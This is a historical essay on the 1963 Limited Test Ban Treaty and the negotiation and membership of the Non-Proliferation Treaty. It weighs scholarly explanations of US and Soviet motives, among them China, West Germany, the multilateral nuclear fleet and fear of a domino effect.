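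Kennedy's treatment of Britain and France supports the charge of unevenness. In December 1962 he agreed to sell Britain submarine-launched missiles for its own warheads, and he offered France similar terms. In July 1963, while Harriman was in Moscow, officials drafted a message expressing willingness to discuss giving France nuclear information. Charles Bohlen, the ambassador in Paris, complained of the message's "fuzziness", according to a footnote to Smith (1963), *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*. In August a reporter asked an American official whether the treaty would let Washington give France nuclear weapons or secrets. The official would say only that the treaty dealt with testing, according to the newspaper report *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*.

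But Britain and France already had the bomb, and Kennedy was much less accommodating to friendly countries that did not. Rusk blocked the suggestion to help India, and Lahti, in a dissertation on American nuclear policy toward allies, describes the administration's effort to arrange regular visits to Israel's reactor at Dimona. Neither case fits a policy aimed only at China and West Germany. Kennedy seems to have accepted the nuclear weapons that friendly countries already had and opposed their spread to other friendly countries. That policy was selective, though less so than Trachtenberg suggests.

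As for a wider settlement, both governments connected the test ban with Germany. Harriman's January proposal paired West Germany with China, and Khrushchev opened the Moscow talks by asking for a non-aggression pact and a German peace treaty as well as a test ban. He later suggested limits on the forces in East and West Germany. According to the State Department's *Telegram 211 from Moscow, July 18*, Gromyko complained that some participants did not grasp how much the non-aggression pact mattered to Moscow. When West Germany worried that East Germany would gain recognition by signing the test ban, Rusk assured Bonn that it would not.

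The Western negotiators, however, tried to keep the test ban separate from other issues. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, Harriman (1963) reported that the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed to seek a test ban "untied to other issues". In Moscow, Harriman then decided to play down a separate agreement against spreading nuclear weapons because he expected the Soviets to bring up the MLF and American nuclear weapons in Europe. Khrushchev accepted the test ban without the nonaggression pact he wanted. The argument that the treaty was part of a wider settlement therefore depends on how the governments behaved over the following years, and tensions over Berlin could have eased for other reasons.

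The test ban was also partly a way to control allies. In his January talk Kennedy said that the planned joint nuclear fleet would preserve American influence in Europe and keep the Europeans "somewhat dependent on U.S. power". He was defending the fleet rather than the test ban, but the ban would also prolong West Germany's dependence on the United States by keeping it from testing a bomb.

### Fallout, public opinion and the Cuban crisis

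The campaign for a test ban was older than the alarm about China. By the mid-1950s, the radioactive fallout that atmospheric tests scattered across the world had become a political issue. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1952 and 1956, called for a ban. According to the National Security Archive, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, saw that a pause in testing would improve America's image. Eisenhower told the National Security Council in May 1954 that Washington could put the Russians "on the spot". Mao did not order a full-scale bomb program until January 1955, so alarm about a Chinese bomb cannot have prompted the idea of a ban.

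Concern about fallout also explains the treaty's terms as well as fear of new nuclear states does, because banning all but underground tests prevents most fallout. Harriman told Khrushchev in private that the ban would ease fears for future generations. Khrushchev agreed that it would satisfy the public about contamination and called this a big thing, but said it would not stop the arms race. Kennedy also appealed to the interests of children and grandchildren when he urged the Senate to approve the treaty that September. Taylor's note is evidence against this explanation, because a president who cared mainly about fallout would have had little reason to plan on lifting the ban as soon as China tested. American tests would only have added to the fallout.

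The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave Kennedy and Khrushchev another reason to reach an agreement. That December, Kennedy wrote in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that perhaps only those who controlled nuclear weapons fully understood the devastation they would cause. In January he told his officials to expect another serious confrontation with Moscow within two years. He called for better relations in a speech on June 10, 1963, which Khrushchev told Harriman was the best by any president since Roosevelt.

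The timing of the treaty does not show whether concern about China produced it. The United States and Britain proposed a ban on the same three kinds of test in August 1962, and the Soviet Union did not accept it until July 1963. Both the Cuban missile crisis and the open break between Moscow and Beijing came in those eleven months. It seems safe to say only that fallout and the fear of war could have led to a test ban without China, since American presidents had been seeking one for years, but that they cannot explain Harriman's instructions about China.

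### What the signatures show

China refused to sign. On August 7 its ambassador in Warsaw, Wang Bingnan, told his American counterpart that the treaty would help the nuclear powers consolidate their monopoly and that it legalized American underground tests (State Department, *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State*, 1963). China exploded its first bomb on October 16, 1964. France, which was still developing its arsenal, also refused to sign.

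The treaty did not stop China, but it may still have been meant to. Kennedy's own actions count against the named-state reading. He had said in January that a treaty without China would "not be very meaningful", and then signed one with little prospect that China would join. Either he wanted the treaty for other reasons too, or he hoped that world opinion would stop China even though the text could not. He was certainly still thinking about China. A week after Harriman initialed the treaty, NZPA-Reuter's *Kennedy Sees Chinese Threat* reported him publicly warning that China might pose the greatest threat to peace since the Second World War.

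More than 90 governments had signed by September 12, and the total soon passed a hundred. Most had never thought of building a bomb. This broad membership does not show whether the treaty was about nuclear testing in general or about China. If Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, as Harriman theorized, every additional signature helped him, including those of countries that no one feared, but a leader worried about fallout would have wanted the same signatures.

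The signatures are also poor evidence of what most members wanted. A country with no nuclear program gave up nothing by signing and could hope for cleaner air. The signatures of West Germany, India, Israel, Sweden and Japan are more informative, because each had the means to consider a bomb and accepted a real restriction. But the treaty still allowed them to develop a bomb and to test underground, as India did in 1974.

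What the leaders did after China's test is better evidence. Kennedy had told Macmillan in June 1963 that the United States would have to resume testing once China tested. When China did test, Lyndon Johnson was president, and he kept the United States in the treaty. Britain and the Soviet Union stayed in too. Johnson's decision does not show what Kennedy wanted, but all three governments evidently found the treaty worth keeping after it could no longer prevent a Chinese bomb. They kept their tests underground, while France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

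## The making of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1961 to 1968

The test ban left its members free to build nuclear weapons. A treaty to stop the weapons from spreading would have to end that freedom and settle what the United States could share with its allies. The dispute over sharing held up the treaty for years. The United States wanted to keep the MLF, a planned NATO fleet that West Germany would share in, and the Soviet Union refused to sign any treaty that allowed it. By the end of 1966 the United States had given up the fleet, and the two governments had the outline of an agreement.

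Scholars have three main explanations for why the superpowers agreed on the treaty. Dane Swango argues that they wanted to stop West Germany and India from getting nuclear weapons. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that each superpower had learned how hard it was to control an ally that had the bomb. Nicholas Miller argues that China's test convinced American officials that one new nuclear state would lead to many. These explanations correspond roughly to three motives: stopping particular states, controlling allies, and preventing the general spread of nuclear weapons.

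### Eisenhower's nuclear sharing

In *Stopping the Bomb*, Miller (2018) describes early American policy as selective, because Washington was fairly relaxed about allies having nuclear weapons. Eisenhower's record supports this. In October 1957 Treasury officials suggested threatening to cut military aid to France unless it gave up its nuclear weapons program. Eisenhower was willing to persuade France but not to coerce it, which he thought would sacrifice everything the United States had built in NATO. In July 1958 a change in the law allowed him to help an ally's nuclear weapons program if the ally had already made "substantial progress". The strategist Albert Wohlstetter later pointed out that this gave other allies a reason to start their own programs.

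Eisenhower's view of nuclear proliferation depended on which country would get the weapons. At a National Security Council meeting in July 1959, he said he could conceive of nothing worse than Israel and Egypt both having nuclear weapons, with which they might destroy each other. He viewed NATO countries differently and was even willing to consider giving West Germany the information to develop its own weapons. When his defense secretary, Neil McElroy, remarked that Germany had been an unstable country, Eisenhower answered that he believed in having one main enemy at a time, which was now the Soviet Union. According to Miller, the government then amended its basic security policy so that the president could give selected allies nuclear information, materials or weapons.

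The United States was also moving warheads to Europe, where NATO allies would have access to them in a crisis. It kept a formal veto over their use, but Trachtenberg concluded that the allies gained effective control over some of them. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), Nuti notes that a congressional committee inspected American bases in 1960 and found that control over the warheads had become dangerously weak.

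Eisenhower proposed the Multilateral Force (MLF) in the last weeks of his presidency. The United States would at first have a veto over the force's missiles, but he expected the MLF to grow into an independent European force. The plan eventually called for surface ships carrying Polaris missiles, with crews from several countries.

### Kennedy and the "number one problem"

Kennedy kept the MLF fleet but changed its purpose. In April 1961 he approved recommendations from Acheson that opposed national nuclear forces, including those of Britain and France. He also ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so allied troops could not fire them without authorization. The United States would now hold a firm veto over the fleet, which was meant to give West Germany enough of a nuclear role that it would not want its own bomb. In Trachtenberg's account, Kennedy thought the fleet was a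 façade with little military value but crucial for keeping West Germany non-nuclear.

Soviet officials thought it would have the opposite effect. In August 1962 Dobrynin told Rusk that Germany was the "number one problem" with the fleet and with any treaty. The following February he threatened that if Washington spread nuclear weapons within NATO, Moscow would see that its own friends received them too.

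Quester (1972), in *Soviet Policy on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, finds this fear partly reasonable. The MLF would have given the Germans only a veto over firing some American missiles, much like the arrangements that already covered American warheads in West Germany. But State Department officials sometimes hinted that a European body might one day fire the missiles without American approval, and German sailors who worked beside the warheads might have come to want more than a veto. Quester also thinks Moscow had a propaganda motive, because East Germany's communist government depended on making West Germany look dangerous.

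American officials refused to give up the fleet. In May 1963 Rusk urged Dobrynin not to let it block a treaty. In July he told Harriman to defend it in Moscow because dropping it would "wreck NATO". Kennedy also wanted to avoid any clause that would stop him from giving weapons to France. Despite his public forecasts that March, he was not worried enough about the spread of nuclear weapons to give up his plans for the alliance.

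### China's test and the Gilpatric Committee

Johnson was at first even more committed to the MLF than Kennedy had been. In June 1964 Rusk asked his colleagues whether the government had seriously considered giving India nuclear weapons once China had them. But by August, as a Chinese test approached, officials at Foster's arms control agency were arguing for a much stricter policy. They predicted that the test would push several countries to build bombs for security or prestige, that regional rivals would follow, and that the world might soon have ten and then twenty nuclear states. They recommended a treaty with Moscow, limits on nuclear exports, and a formal assurance that the MLF would create no new nuclear powers. Llewellyn Thompson, a senior State Department official, objected to constraining the MLF.

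China tested its bomb on October 16. Johnson asked Bundy for a "harder look at the problem of nuclear spread", and in November he appointed the committee under Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense. Gavin, who studied its records, found that it considered four options:

1. Accept further proliferation, either because no one could stop it or because it would help in some cases.
2. Keep the existing policy of opposing it where opposition was cheap.
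3. Accept "substantial costs and risks" to prevent it.
4. Make prevention the first priority of American foreign policy, and try to reverse existing nuclear programs as well.

The first option had serious supporters. Two days before Johnson appointed the committee, Rusk said he could imagine situations in which Japan or India should have its own nuclear weapons. Under Secretary of State George Ball suggested a pool of American weapons that the two countries could draw on. Ball also defended the MLF, saying that the United States could not treat the Germans as second-class citizens. John McCloy, a member of the committee, feared that without the MLF the Germans would make their own arrangements with Moscow.

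Most of these men also wanted to limit the number of independent arsenals, but they disagreed with Gilpatric about how other countries would react to nuclear sharing. Rusk predicted that without the MLF, West Germany would seek its own weapons or a joint force with France. He thought access to American weapons would satisfy countries that might otherwise build their own, whereas Gilpatric thought any exception would encourage others.

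In a memorandum of December 4, Gilpatric explained how this might happen. An Indian bomb could lead Pakistan, then Egypt, then Israel to build one, and a Japanese bomb could have the same effect on Germany and Italy. He believed the United States could safely drop the MLF because West Germany was too dependent on Washington to defy it by building a bomb. State Department officials wrote three days later that even a small chance of halting the spread might be "worth a dozen MLFs". When Rusk met the committee in January and argued for judging each country separately, Gilpatric asked how anyone could do so when each case affected the others so much.

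Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara changed sides during these weeks. In December he had supported a shared nuclear force for Asia. On January 7 he told the committee that "selective proliferation", in which he included the MLF, would be impossible to control, and he called for a broad treaty. Hal Brands, whose history of the committee Miller cites, thinks this briefing decided the outcome. McCloy wrote to Gilpatric on January 8 that abandoning the MLF would be at least as dangerous as the spread of nuclear weapons.

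The committee nevertheless declared itself unanimous when it reported to Johnson on January 21, 1965. It recommended a non-proliferation treaty, a ban on all nuclear tests, regional nuclear-free zones and controls on sensitive technology. It also proposed that Washington use security guarantees and sanctions to influence countries that were considering the bomb. Some of its toughest advice concerned allies. It said the United States should oppose France's arsenal and warn West Germany that American troops would leave if the Germans built a bomb. But it asked Johnson only to guarantee an American veto over the MLF's missiles, not to abandon the force.

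Historians disagree about whether Johnson accepted this advice. In mid-December, before the committee finished, he had told officials not to press for a binding agreement on the fleet. After receiving the report, he did little for five months. In June 1965 he ordered the arms control agency to prepare a program against the spread of nuclear weapons. He and Bundy had revised the order to give the agency a larger role. Brands concludes that Johnson's policy from then on closely resembled the committee's advice, and H-Diplo/ISSF's *Forum 21* describes the committee's work as a turning point.

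### India and the agreed text

The first American draft of the treaty, in 1965, permitted the MLF and required international safeguards. The Soviet draft that followed prohibited the MLF and did not mention safeguards.

By then, American officials were increasingly worried about India. Adrian Fisher, the deputy head of the arms control agency, called India the "most immediate problem" in August 1965, and Bundy agreed. In January 1966, intelligence analysts judged that India was the only country likely to pursue nuclear weapons soon. They expected an Indian or Israeli bomb to lead Pakistan and Egypt to seek one, and to weaken restraint in countries such as Sweden.

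In June McNamara wrote to Rusk that the pressure in India was reason enough to reconsider the American position on the treaty. He suggested language that would guarantee each nuclear power a veto over its own weapons. Ball had wanted to make American weapons available to India eighteen months earlier. He now told Johnson that India would almost certainly build a bomb unless something changed, and that this could set off a chain reaction.

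The German obstacle to a treaty was also becoming smaller. In November 1965 Bundy noticed that West German leaders no longer expected the MLF to happen, and he told Johnson that this might make a treaty possible. Washington persuaded the West Germans to accept a new NATO committee, the Nuclear Planning Group, which gave allies a role in planning instead of a share in the weapons. McNamara said in December 1966 that the group would "end talk of the Multilateral Force".

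Quester gives more weight to politics in West Germany, where the government had supported the MLF mainly because Washington urged it to. In late 1966 the Social Democrats, who opposed German nuclear weapons, joined the government in Bonn, and the United States could drop the MLF without embarrassing its ally much. Giving it up was therefore an easier concession in 1966 than it would have been in 1963, and is weaker evidence of a new fear than it first appears.

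The two governments reached a tentative agreement by the end of 1966 and presented a joint draft in 1967. They worded its ban on transfers vaguely enough that each could interpret it differently if the question of a shared force returned. The treaty opened for signature in 1968.

### Two explanations: targets and unreliable allies

Swango argued in a 2009 dissertation, which Miller summarizes, that Moscow wanted above all to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, and Washington wanted above all to stop India. He identifies India by elimination. American officials expected Moscow to restrain Eastern Europe, and they thought they had enough leverage over their own allies in NATO and Asia. That left the nonaligned states, and India was the most important of those with nuclear ambitions. Swango believes that American concessions in 1966 show that the concern behind the treaty's equal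 terms was narrow.

The timing supports him, because American officials made their final push for the treaty as they grew alarmed about India. But they were also worried about other countries. In October 1965 Rusk suggested to Gromyko that the superpowers coordinate their policies to stop Egypt and Israel from getting the bomb. In July 1966 the State Department warned Israel that it could "forget US support" if it went nuclear, and in the same period Washington gave Japan stronger promises of protection. Israel and Japan were friends over whom the United States supposedly already had enough leverage.

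The second explanation begins with France and China. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that both superpowers at first hoped to gain from selected allies having nuclear weapons. In their account, the superpowers then learned from France's behavior in NATO and China's quarrel with Moscow that an ally with the bomb could do without its protector. Both became willing to bear the burden of a general ban, but neither could sustain enforcement alone while the other armed its allies.

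Coe and Vaynman use this argument to combine two older interpretations of the treaty. In the more familiar one, outlined in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Forum 8* (2015), states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, partly in return for a promise of disarmament. In the other, the nuclear powers formed a cartel and imposed their terms on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman think most states complied willingly, leaving few enough holdouts for the superpowers to coerce. They call the arrangement collusion because the superpowers reached it privately, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of particular states. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, also regards superpower cooperation as the foundation of the system and warns that great-power competition is now eroding it.

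Coe developed the argument further in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's book. He wrote that if the United States let its friends have nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would do the same for its own. Neither side would gain much advantage over the other, and both would lose influence over their allies. Dobrynin's threat of February 1963 and Kennedy's worry that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask Moscow for help with nuclear weapons both fit this reasoning well.

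The dates are a problem for the Soviet half of the argument. China broke with Moscow before it had a bomb, so nuclear weapons cannot have caused the break. At most, Soviet leaders learned that they had been helping to arm a state that was about to become a rival. According to Quester, they first explicitly proposed measures against the spread of nuclear weapons in September 1957, before the break, when they were still assisting China. They risked little by making such proposals at the time, because the proposals usually came with bans on nuclear use that Washington would not accept.

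### Miller's explanation, with an illustration

Miller agrees that the United States wanted to stop India from acquiring nuclear weapons and to keep its influence over allies. But he thinks neither aim explains a ban without exceptions. He argues that such a ban makes sense only if officials expect one exception to lead to others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enemy of the United States might build a bomb if a US ally does, but will not otherwise. If Washington accepts the ally's bomb, it gains 2 points but loses 20 if the enemy follows, so its expected result is 2 minus 20 multiplied by the chance that the enemy follows. If it stops the ally, it loses 3 points whatever that chance is.

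| Chance that the enemy follows | Result of accepting the ally's bomb | Result of stopping it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 − 2 = 0 | −3 | Accept |
| 25% | 2 − 5 = −3 | −3 | Equal |
| 50% | 2 − 10 = −8 | −3 | Stop |

Stopping an ally from building a bomb is worthwhile only when the chance that an enemy would build one in response exceeds 25 percent. An official who thinks the chance is lower can reasonably share Eisenhower's tolerance, but should oppose the ally's bomb if his estimate rises above that level, even if nothing else has changed. A treaty without exceptions makes sense only if the chance is high enough for nearly every friendly country. Otherwise Washington would do better to exempt the countries whose bombs would not lead an enemy to build its own.

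Only the increase in the enemy's chance of building a bomb matters. If the ally's bomb would raise that chance from 30 to 50 percent, the increase would be 20 points, and accepting the ally's bomb would still be slightly better. American analysts reasoned this way in 1957, when they judged that China and Japan would probably consider nuclear weapons whatever happened in Europe.

The other explanations can be expressed with the same numbers. If lost influence makes an ally's bomb a loss of 2 points for the United States, instead of a gain of 2, the threshold falls from 25 to 5 percent. If the loss is 4 points, Washington should stop the ally even when no one would follow, which is close to Coe and Vaynman's position. If the bomb is still a gain of 2 points but Soviet help reduces the burden of stopping the ally from 3 points to 1, the threshold is 15 percent. Domino fear and lost influence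 therefore both strengthen the case for stopping the ally, and the historical question is which of them changed enough to alter the policy.

### Intelligence estimates before and after the test

Miller's best evidence that fear of a nuclear domino effect changed is a pair of National Intelligence Estimates, American intelligence agencies' most authoritative assessments. In June 1963, analysts counted eight countries with the technical means to build a bomb and thought only China was working on one. They wrote that India "probably would not" start a weapons program in response to a Chinese test. Soon after China's test in 1964, they put the chance that India would seek nuclear weapons at better than even.

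He finds a similar change in what governments did. He writes in the roundtable that before 1964 Washington considered helping France acquire the bomb, gave European allies considerable control over American weapons and rarely threatened sanctions. Afterward it threatened and used sanctions much more often, including against allies, and opposed new nuclear states everywhere, at least in words. Scheinman (2021) similarly writes that alarm over China turned the Johnson administration away from nuclear sharing in Europe and toward a global treaty.

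Earlier evidence makes the contrast less sharp. Matthew Fuhrmann, another contributor to the roundtable, points to a May 1957 memorandum in which CIA analysts thought it "almost certain" that West Germany would follow if France began making weapons on its own. Analysts wrote the next year that French and German programs would put strong pressure on Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands. Miller accepts that such fears existed before 1964 and that the size of the increase is uncertain. He could not measure it across all intelligence reports because the government has released only some of them.

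Julia Macdonald asked why analysts changed their minds so quickly about China's nuclear test, which they had been expecting for years. Miller's most convincing answer is that they were responding to new information, because Indians began debating a bomb of their own soon after the test. The fear that nuclear weapons would spread also had some basis. The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014) quotes work in which Miller found that India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia all began moving toward nuclear weapons after China's test. He argues in a separate article that U.S. efforts to stop the others are part of the reason only India went on to build an arsenal.

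Coe draws a different conclusion from that success. He asks why Washington, if it could stop most countries after China, Israel and India had the bomb, could not have stopped them after letting a few friends have it. He suggests that China's test may instead have shown officials a gap in their policy. They had relied on arrangements with industrial allies, and now a poor country had built a bomb. The Gilpatric Committee did note that China had shown what a country could do with "modest industrial resources". But it also warned of a chain of new nuclear states, so the gap does not replace domino fear as an explanation.

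Jayita Sarkar asked whether the Chinese and Indian tests alarmed Washington far more than the British and French ones because China and India were poor, non-Western countries. Miller replied that Britain and France had an enemy that already possessed the bomb, whereas China had several rivals that did not. He also pointed to the strong American pressure on West Germany and Israel, and said he found few signs in the documents that Washington thought this way.

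One document he quotes elsewhere does support Sarkar. In January 1965 the Gilpatric Committee discussed an internal paper that proposed a modern "Concert of Europe", in which the superpowers and Europe would cooperate in "preventing the turmoil of the non-European world from threatening their security". The proposal reflected fear of a chain of new nuclear states, but also a view about which parts of the world were dangerous.

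### France or China?

Miller and Coe disagree most directly about when American policy changed. Coe thinks the change began in 1961, after France's test and well before China's. He cites Kennedy's opposition to allied arsenals, the locks on American weapons, the new veto over the MLF, the arms control agency and the test ban. Miller answers that these steps reflected Kennedy's own beliefs and his concern about West Germany and China, and that there is little evidence France's bomb caused them. Kennedy later offered France missiles if it would join the MLF. He also kept the MLF, the main obstacle to a treaty, and Coe and Vaynman themselves write that Washington dropped it after deliberations that followed China's test.

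Miller is more persuasive about the treaty itself, but the wider change in US policy was less sudden than he suggests. In April 1964, six months before China's test, Johnson ordered his officials not to help France build nuclear warheads or a national force to deliver them. This reversed Kennedy's policy, and worry about an independent ally explains it better than a reaction to a Chinese test does. The arms control agency also called for a treaty before the test, although it did so because its staff expected China to test.

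Miller concedes that influence mattered. Besides the Gilpatric Committee's warning about influence, he notes that some officials saw the British and French arsenals as obstacles to American control of NATO. But officials who wanted to control allies did not all favor the same policy. McCloy and Ball wanted to keep Germany loyal, so they concluded that Washington should share nuclear weapons with it. McNamara and Gilpatric won the argument by predicting what other countries would do.

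### Nuclear parity and Soviet motives

Nuti attributes the treaty largely to the changing balance between the superpowers. When Soviet missiles could not yet reach the United States in large numbers, Washington could strengthen NATO by stationing nuclear weapons in Europe and sharing some control over them. Once the Soviet Union could strike American cities, an ally able to fire nuclear weapons could bring about the destruction of the United States. The crises over Berlin and Cuba made that danger vivid. Both superpowers wanted to stabilize Europe and keep nuclear weapons under central control, and Nuti regards non-proliferation as partly a result of this change. The French general Pierre Gallois drew the opposite lesson at the time, arguing that Washington should encourage allied arsenals to keep Moscow under pressure.

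Vulnerability explains Kennedy's locks on nuclear weapons and the American retreat from nuclear sharing well, and both began before China's test. It explains American concern about India less well, because an Indian bomb would not have given anyone a new way to drag the United States into a war over Berlin. Yet McNamara and Johnson were discussing India in June 1966 when they decided to hurry.

Nuti believes that Germany was the Soviet Union's main concern all along. He cites research by Balázs Szalontai, who quotes a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations as saying that the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany). The diplomat thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, while a West German one would raise the danger of a third world war. India's criticism of the treaty in 1967 and 1968 annoyed Moscow, apparently because it might encourage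 West Germany to resist as well.

Quester is more cautious about explaining Soviet policy by Germany alone. By sponsoring the treaty, Moscow shared the blame for it in countries such as India, Egypt and Cuba. It could have avoided this by copying France, which hoped that nuclear weapons would not spread but did not support concrete steps to stop them. Soviet leaders also had reasons to worry about other regions. They helped negotiate peace between India and Pakistan after the 1965 war, and in 1967 they saw Israel defeat its Arab neighbors.

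The evidence for either view is thin. Quester was writing in 1972, mostly from public statements and votes, and one diplomat may have been repeating an official line or trying to reassure his listener. Miller leaves open whether Soviet leaders ever feared a domino effect as American leaders did. But for about four years they rejected any treaty that would allow the MLF, even though delay gave countries such as India more time to build a bomb. A government that mainly feared the general spread of nuclear weapons had reason to settle earlier. The same argument applies to the United States, which held on to the MLF plan for most of that period. Both governments cared more about Germany's place in Europe than about a treaty until the American government changed its mind.

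### Which countries did officials fear?

Fear of a domino effect may partly be fear of particular states. In the illustration, the large loss comes from an enemy's bomb, and an official who makes that calculation does not object to nuclear weapons in general. The Gilpatric Committee's forecasts also kept leading to Germany. Gilpatric's chain of December 1964 ran from Japan to Germany and Italy, and the chain in the January 1965 paper ran from India to Pakistan and then to Germany. If officials could not tolerate a German bomb in particular, their fear of a chain was partly a fear of Germany, and it was closer to Moscow's fear than it appeared.

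That interpretation does not cover everything the committee wrote. Its members thought new arsenals would make the balance with Moscow less stable even if friendly countries held them, and Gilpatric feared that the United States might be drawn into a nuclear war involving China, Japan or India. Officials also disagreed about which country would get the bomb next. Their forecasts included Indonesia, Australia, Israel, Egypt and Sweden, as well as the countries Gilpatric had named. American officials could bargain with a particular country or threaten it, and did some of this with India, Israel and West Germany, but they could not make separate arrangements for a list that kept changing. With a rule for every state without the bomb, they did not have to predict which would be next.

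## Who joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and whom it was enforced against

The superpowers settled the NPT's main terms between themselves, but the treaty could work only if other governments joined and someone acted against those that refused or cheated. Member states had their own motives for joining. Ireland, for example, had argued for a treaty years before the United States was willing to make any concessions to get one.

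### The Irish resolutions

Frank Aiken argued in general terms that any new nuclear state would be dangerous. But Sokolski, in *What Does the History of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Tell Us about Its Future?*, argues that the central worry behind the resolutions Aiken put to the United Nations between 1958 and 1961 was the transfer of American nuclear weapons to West Germany and NATO. Under the "dual key" arrangement for these weapons, the United States kept the warheads, its allies had artillery and aircraft that could deliver them, and both had to agree before anyone fired. Neutral governments and the Soviet bloc had some reason to doubt that American control was complete, as they did, since one congressional investigation found German aircraft fueled, ready to take off and loaded with American nuclear weapons.

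The superpowers' positions shifted as the wording of the resolutions changed from year to year. The 1959 text allowed American weapons in Europe as long as the United States controlled them, so Washington supported it and Moscow opposed it. In 1960 Ireland asked the nuclear states to declare immediately that they would not hand over control of their weapons or the information needed to make them. Moscow supported this text, but Washington, which was promoting a shared NATO fleet, objected that no one could verify such a promise. In 1961 Sweden proposed asking states without nuclear weapons under what conditions they would agree to refuse other countries' weapons on their soil. Washington objected because its allies were hosting American weapons. That December the General Assembly unanimously approved an Irish resolution that called for a treaty but did not address the stationing of weapons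 abroad.

Both superpowers evidently judged each text by how it would affect NATO. Aiken worried about the spread of nuclear weapons everywhere, with West Germany the most pressing case. He warned that power reactors would supply many governments with plutonium, and that an ally given nuclear weapons might one day use them for blackmail, possibly against the country that had supplied them.

Aiken originally proposed that the nuclear states keep control of their weapons while all others went without and accepted inspection. He thought this would make every state safer, so he asked for neither disarmament nor help with nuclear power in return. By 1966, some states wanted more. India's delegate told the UN that the dangers of spread "pale into the background" beside the arms race between the nuclear powers, and Egypt's delegate wanted the treaty to state what those powers would do with their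 existing weapons. The final text included promises on disarmament talks and peaceful nuclear technology.

Hunt (2013) argues that states without nuclear weapons shaped this bargain, and the treaty's duration is a good example. Both superpowers wanted it to be permanent. *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) reports that Switzerland objected in 1967 that states without nuclear weapons could not bind themselves indefinitely, and that West Germany and Italy also opposed a permanent treaty. The superpowers had to accept a term of 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend the treaty.

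The motive behind these demands is unclear. A government might ask for disarmament because it feared the superpowers' arsenals, or because it wanted a respectable reason not to join the treaty. India, which made some of the strongest demands, never joined.

### West Germany signs

West Germany had to decide whether to join a coalition partly directed against it. Its leaders knew that Moscow wanted the treaty to restrain them. In 1967 Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger complained of nuclear complicity between the superpowers, and his government never signed. Willy Brandt, a Social Democrat, became chancellor in October 1969, and West Germany signed on November 28. Brandt wanted better relations with Moscow and Eastern Europe, which would have been hard to get if he refused the treaty.

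West Germany gave up less by signing the NPT than it might seem, because it had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its soil and the United States had already dropped the plan for a shared nuclear fleet. The treaty extended West Germany's promise to cover acquiring nuclear weapons from any source, and it opened the country's civilian nuclear industry to IAEA inspection. West German officials worried that inspectors would learn commercial secrets, so they delayed ratification until Euratom, the European atomic energy community, had agreed with the IAEA on how to divide the inspections. West Germany ratified the treaty in May 1975.

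The treaty probably did not change West German conduct much. Bonn had no bomb program in 1969, it depended on American troops, and its new government opposed nuclear weapons. The best argument that the treaty mattered is that it constrained later governments. A chancellor who wanted a bomb would have had to deceive inspectors or give three months' notice of withdrawal, and either course risked alarming Moscow and the allies. No chancellor tried, so we cannot tell how much this constraint mattered.

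Moscow's behavior changed more visibly. In the Maddux and Macdonald forum, Nuti cites Szalontai's finding that the Soviet Union refrained from criticizing India's nuclear test of May 1974. One reason was that West Germany had by then accepted the treaty, although it would not ratify it for another year. Another was that a nuclear India might help to balance China. This fits a named-state motive, since a government with that motive would care less about applying the rule to a friend once its main target had accepted it.

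### Who joined quickly and who waited

West Germany could afford to renounce the bomb because it had American protection. Verdier built a general theory on this point. He treats the treaty as a contract that the superpowers offered to pairs of local rivals. Each rival does best if it alone has nuclear weapons and worst if only the other has them. Let *z* be the intensity of the rivalry, *c* the cost of building weapons, *a* the reward for joining and *d* the penalty for staying out. A state joins if

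*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*

The reward and the penalty together must therefore make up for what the state gives up, which is the value of the weapons in its rivalry minus the cost of building them.

As an invented example, suppose that weapons cost 4, the treaty's standard reward is 2 and the penalty for staying out is 1. A state whose rivalry has an intensity of 6 gives up 2 (6 minus 4) by joining. It joins because the reward and the avoided penalty are together worth 3. At an intensity of 9, it gives up 5, so it joins only if a superpower adds 2, perhaps through a security guarantee. At 15, it gives up 11, and the superpowers would have to add 8. If they think one more member is worth less than 8, they leave the state out and punish it.

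South Korea belonged to the middle group. When it arranged to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium for a bomb, the United States blocked the deal. It threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for an American reactor under construction and promised to keep its forces in South Korea.

Verdier tested the theory on 157 countries, leaving out the five recognized nuclear powers. He followed each country until it ratified the treaty or the data ended in 2002, and estimated how its circumstances affected its chance of ratifying at any given time. The table shows the main results, each with the other factors held constant.

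| Circumstance | Effect on the rate of joining |
|---|---|
| A long-running rivalry with another state | 41% lower |
| A formal defense guarantee from a superpower, outside Latin America | 71% higher |
| Membership of the Rio Pact, the American alliance with Latin America | 57% lower |
| Income per person one standard deviation above average | 35% lower |
| Population one standard deviation above average | 23% lower |
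| The years 1991 to 2002, compared with earlier years | 131% higher |

A long-running rivalry here means at least six militarized disputes within twenty years. If 10 in 100 states without such a rival joined the treaty in a given year, about 6 in 100 comparable states with one would join.

The evidence on whether a rival's membership matters is weaker. Verdier measured how many of a country's neighbors had ratified, giving more weight to powerful ones. Countries joined faster when more of their neighbors had, but the result was significant only at the looser 10 percent level. The measure also mixes friendly neighbors with hostile ones, so it can't show whether states were waiting for their rivals, as Pakistan said it was waiting for India.

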